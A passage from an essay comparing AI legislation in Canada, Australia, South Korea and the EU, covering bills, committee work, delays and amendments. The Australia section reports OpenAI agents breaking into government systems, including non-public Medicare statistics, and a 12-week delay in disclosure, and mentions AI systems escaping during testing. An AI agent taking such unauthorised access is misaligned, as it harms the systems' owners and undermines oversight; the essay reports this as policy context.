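Mark Carney's government has since dealt with AI through separate measures. Within two weeks in June 2026, it published an AI strategy and introduced a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would also require companies that run AI chatbots to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for users who talk about suicide, self-harm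 or violence.

In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. People said much the same about AIDA in 2022. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted the government to go further and address chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

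The November 2026 budget was mostly about building and buying AI. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) lists plans for 500 megawatts of computing capacity for Canadian companies and an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. The government appears to have brought back no general AI law. If it does introduce one, it will be regulating a company it partly owns, a more serious form of the earlier complaint about the commissioner.

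### Australia: three changes of plan in two years

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Its paper set out three ways to make them law: amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law that other laws would follow, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy.

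In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee on adopting AI favoured a single Act. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) asked for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation", with a general definition of high-risk AI and a list of examples. The committee wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as large language models, whatever people used them for.

In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, two opposition senators on the committee, accused ministers of neglecting AI's threats and complained that "absolutely nothing has happened" over the previous ten months. But they also wanted any policy to leave room for new jobs and higher productivity.

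Australian governments are expected to answer Senate committees within three months. This answer took about 16 months, and by the time it arrived the government had changed its position. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails and instead promised "targeted laws where needed" in a section called *Keep Australians safe*. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, supported this approach in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, arguing that governments should write technology-specific rules only as a last resort.

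In its formal reply on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) grouped the committee's recommendations by theme. It answered the three on a new AI law together with several others, without accepting or rejecting any of them, which makes its response harder to check than a refusal would have been. It did not mention the guardrails it had previously proposed. It said that existing laws would remain the foundation, and that its new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator.

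That policy lasted about three months. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that he would legislate national AI standards after all, and set up an Office of AI in his department to draft them. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he expected a bill in early 2027. The announcement focused on data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists. By 18 September the proposals also covered the safety of frontier models. The newsletter writer cmwlsn (2026) welcomed this in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, noting that experts had been "banging on about" the subject.

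Less than a week later, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into government websites. On 18 June it reached non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI discovered the breach in August and emailed a publicly available government address on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI said the agent had not seen anyone's health records.

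A joint committee of both Houses, already holding an inquiry into AI, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, a week before British MPs did so in London. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Kwon was more senior than the witness OpenAI sent to London, probably because the company had more to apologise for in Sydney.

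Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts first, and had learned that it was better to give people partial information than to wait. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is probably the most useful thing the committee learned, because a reporting law would have shortened the 12 weeks, but the government would still have relied on OpenAI to notice the breach.

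KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that when another OpenAI agent hacked a state government system, the company gave notice within 48 hours. So public embarrassment can change a company's behaviour without a law, though the change may not outlast the embarrassment.

The committee did not wait for its final report. It wrote to Albanese with early recommendations on 12 October, and on 10 November he announced plans for a regulator with powers to impose large penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out what frontier companies would have to do:

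- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators test their models
- report incidents to the government quickly
- publish their safety and security plans.

The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) that the rules would apply to companies operating in Australia, so a foreign developer could not avoid them just by training its models elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute would provide expertise, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Britain's BIST Committee recommended the same division of roles eight days later. But none of the safeguards on the Australian list would let the regulator pause a training run.

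The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review of the Medicare breach. One, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, was to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to find an employee who intended the harm, as they would have struggled to do at Fernhill, the invented company whose agent broke into a hospital supplier.

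The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, two weeks after the announcement. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) picks out several that go beyond the government's plan. Evaluators working inside an AI company would have "employee-like access" to its systems. Regulators could not use certain compulsory incident reports to punish the company that filed them, though they could still investigate independently. That should make companies more willing to report early. Developers that train their models abroad might meet the testing rules through other countries' safety institutes. Britain's AISI could therefore test a model to satisfy an Australian legal duty even though it has no legal right to test it for Britain.

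The hearing and the breach probably made the plan tougher and faster rather than creating it. Ministers said that their plan matched the committee's early recommendations, and the letter clearly reached them early enough to influence it. But the September proposals already included frontier safety. Some officials may have known about the breach by then, since OpenAI had sent its email eight days earlier, but the decision to legislate came in July, before even OpenAI had found the breach.

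Australia still has no bill, no threshold for which companies the rules cover, and no start date. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the government was still writing the legislation in November. Australia is roughly where Britain was in January 2025, having made a firm promise but not yet done the hard drafting.

Australia also has far fewer people to do the testing. The government gave its AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, less than a tenth of the budget of the UK's AISI. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked about the people who would carry out the tests, "Where are those people in the plan?"

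### South Korea: 19 bills become one

South Korean legislators first introduced an AI bill in July 2020. Several more followed, and all lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the next Assembly, from both the governing and opposition parties, introduced 19 more bills. The science committee merged these into a single bill, known as the AI Basic Act, and approved it unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon.

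In South Korea, a parliamentary committee settled most of the disagreement between the parties before the final vote on the country's AI law. An earlier version of the bill would have let companies launch AI products first and face regulation later. Civil society groups and the country's human rights commission objected, and the final Act left that principle out.

A second committee, which checks bills for legal problems, passed the text on 17 December. Some members still disagreed with parts of it, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported a promise of follow-up legislation. The full Assembly approved the bill on 26 December by 260 votes out of 264, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* (2025). President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the Assembly had already impeached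 him. An AI bill can therefore pass during a political crisis, especially if the parties have already agreed on the text.

Much of the Act promotes the industry. It requires a national AI plan every three years and supports data centres, research and small companies. Its rules are fairly light and fall mainly on three groups:

- Companies offering generative AI must tell users about it and label some of what it produces.
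- Companies offering "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, must manage its risks and provide human oversight.
- Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce safety risks. A later decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, the same as California's.

South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and investigate suspected violations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. But the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is a small amount for a big AI company.

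The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect on 22 January 2026. Members merged nine more bills into one and passed it at the end of December 2025, mainly to encourage AI in public services and make it easier for vulnerable people to use, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the amendment also renamed the national AI committee and defined training data.

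The Act's first year provides very little evidence of whether its rules work. Before the Act took effect, the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year, so that companies could adjust. That is a sensible way to introduce unfamiliar rules, but it means nobody yet knows what happens when a company refuses to follow them.

### The European Union: a law passed and then postponed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, which sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, classify some as high-risk, and place few or no rules on most. The Commission had not designed these categories for a single model that can write a poem, screen a job application and find a flaw in a bank's software.

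Two committees of the European Parliament, on the internal market and on civil liberties, shared the work on the bill and were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023 they approved duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models that other products are built on. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, test their models with independent experts, and register them in an EU database. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training, a requirement close to what British peers asked for two years later.

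Member governments then had to agree, and France, Germany and Italy resisted. They had European start-ups to protect and wanted developers to write their own codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules but split them into two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide documentation and a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above the 10²⁵ threshold, must also evaluate them for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

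This is the clearest example in the four cases of a committee changing what an AI law covers. Members of the European Parliament could do this because they had a bill to amend and governments could not pass the law without them.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The general-purpose rules began to apply in August 2025. The main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days before then, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved that date. These were the first formal amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

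The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit checks and policing, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery will follow on 2 August 2028. A job applicant in Paris who suspects that software rejected her because of her age will have to wait over a year for the protection the law promised.

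The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the guidance they needed to comply. Pinsent Masons explains that the delay gives policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, but technical standards are supposed to specify how accurate they must be and how companies can prove it. The standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a company could have spent a lot of money trying to comply and then found that it had misjudged what was required.

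The late standards were a fair reason for delay, but not the only one. The heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation generally.

The Commission first suggested starting the rules once the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Governments and the Parliament preferred the fixed dates described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

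The Omnibus also made parts of the law stricter. It bans AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus widens the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It also gives companies more freedom to use personal data to look for bias, according to the same update. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Omnibus postponed only particular duties and kinds of system and left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged.

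### Do broad bills fail more often?

Four cases are too few to show how common any outcome is, especially since these were chosen because their outcomes differed. They can only show that a general rule has exceptions. The governments also work in different ways, and the newer laws and plans are too recent to tell whether they make anyone safer.

| | What it covers | What was left for later | What happened |
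|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA | High-impact AI, mostly in business | At first, the meaning of "high-impact" | Died after two and a half years |
| Australia's 2024 guardrails | High-risk AI across the economy | The kind of law to use | Never became a bill |
| Australia's 2026 plan | Frontier companies | Thresholds, penalties and start date | Bill expected in early 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI across the economy, with extra duties for some systems | Technical thresholds | Passed about four and a half years after the first bill |
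| EU AI Act | AI across its uses, plus general-purpose models | Technical standards | Passed just over three years after the proposal |

Legislatures passed two of the three broad AI bills that reached them. Neither of the narrow ones, Australia's new plan and Britain's promised frontier bill, has been introduced. A broad AI bill can therefore pass, and narrowing a bill does not guarantee that it will move quickly.

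How politicians combined subjects seems to have mattered more than how many uses of AI a bill covered. Canada's AI provisions had to wait for a difficult privacy reform in the same bill, and a British AI bill that covered copyright might similarly have to wait for ministers to settle the copyright dispute. The Korean committee combined 19 bills, but all of them were about AI and the parties wanted most of them.

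The EU is a better test of how breadth affects a law than a comparison between countries, because its AI law contains both broad and narrow rules. The rules for general-purpose models started on time, while the rules for recruitment, credit and other everyday uses did not. This may be because the general-purpose rules cover fewer companies, and those companies could follow a voluntary code of practice instead of waiting for formal standards. But fewer companies and simpler guidance are much of what people mean by a narrow law. The EU's experience therefore gives some support to passing a frontier bill first, though it is evidence about putting rules into practice rather than getting them through a parliament.

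### Does it help to leave the detail for later?

Leaving technical details for the government to set later can help a bill pass. The Korean Assembly did not have to agree on a computing threshold during a constitutional crisis, because the government could set one afterwards.

A bill can leave out technical details such as a computing threshold, but it should settle political choices such as whether it covers hiring software, because the people affected will want to argue about those before the law binds them. Canada's AIDA left out that kind of choice as if it were a technical detail. When the minister finally supplied the answer, the committee had to start considering what was in some ways a new bill.

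The EU's AI Act itself said which uses were high-risk, so companies knew that the rules applied to them. But they lacked the technical guidance, and lawmakers had fixed a start date before anyone knew when that guidance would be ready. A British bill could have the same problem if it required safety assessments from a set date but left AISI or a new regulator to explain later what makes a good assessment.

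Legislatures could reduce that risk by starting with duties that need little guidance. A developer can report a serious incident or let an inspector in without waiting for a technical standard. The duty to prove that a model is safe could follow once someone has worked out how to prove it. Australia could still introduce the duties in this order because ministers have not yet set any dates.

### Does an early law need early revision?

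Both of the broad AI laws have been amended, South Korea's about three weeks before it took effect and the EU's within two years. Opponents of an early British law could reasonably say this happens when legislators act before they understand a technology.

Most of the Korean amendment added help for public bodies and vulnerable users, which does not suggest that the original rules were a mistake. The EU conceded much more by postponing some of its most important protections, although it kept them and added new bans. Neither legislature repealed its law and started again.

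Australia also revised its approach, even though it waited to legislate. Its government proposed broad guardrails in 2024, dropped them in 2025, and in 2026 first defended existing law and then promised a new regulator. Companies had to follow each change without ever having a new law to comply with. Australia may still write a better law because it waited, particularly on AI systems escaping during testing, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2024. But before any such law was in place, an AI agent got into the country's health insurance system, and its developer took 12 weeks to tell Australia.
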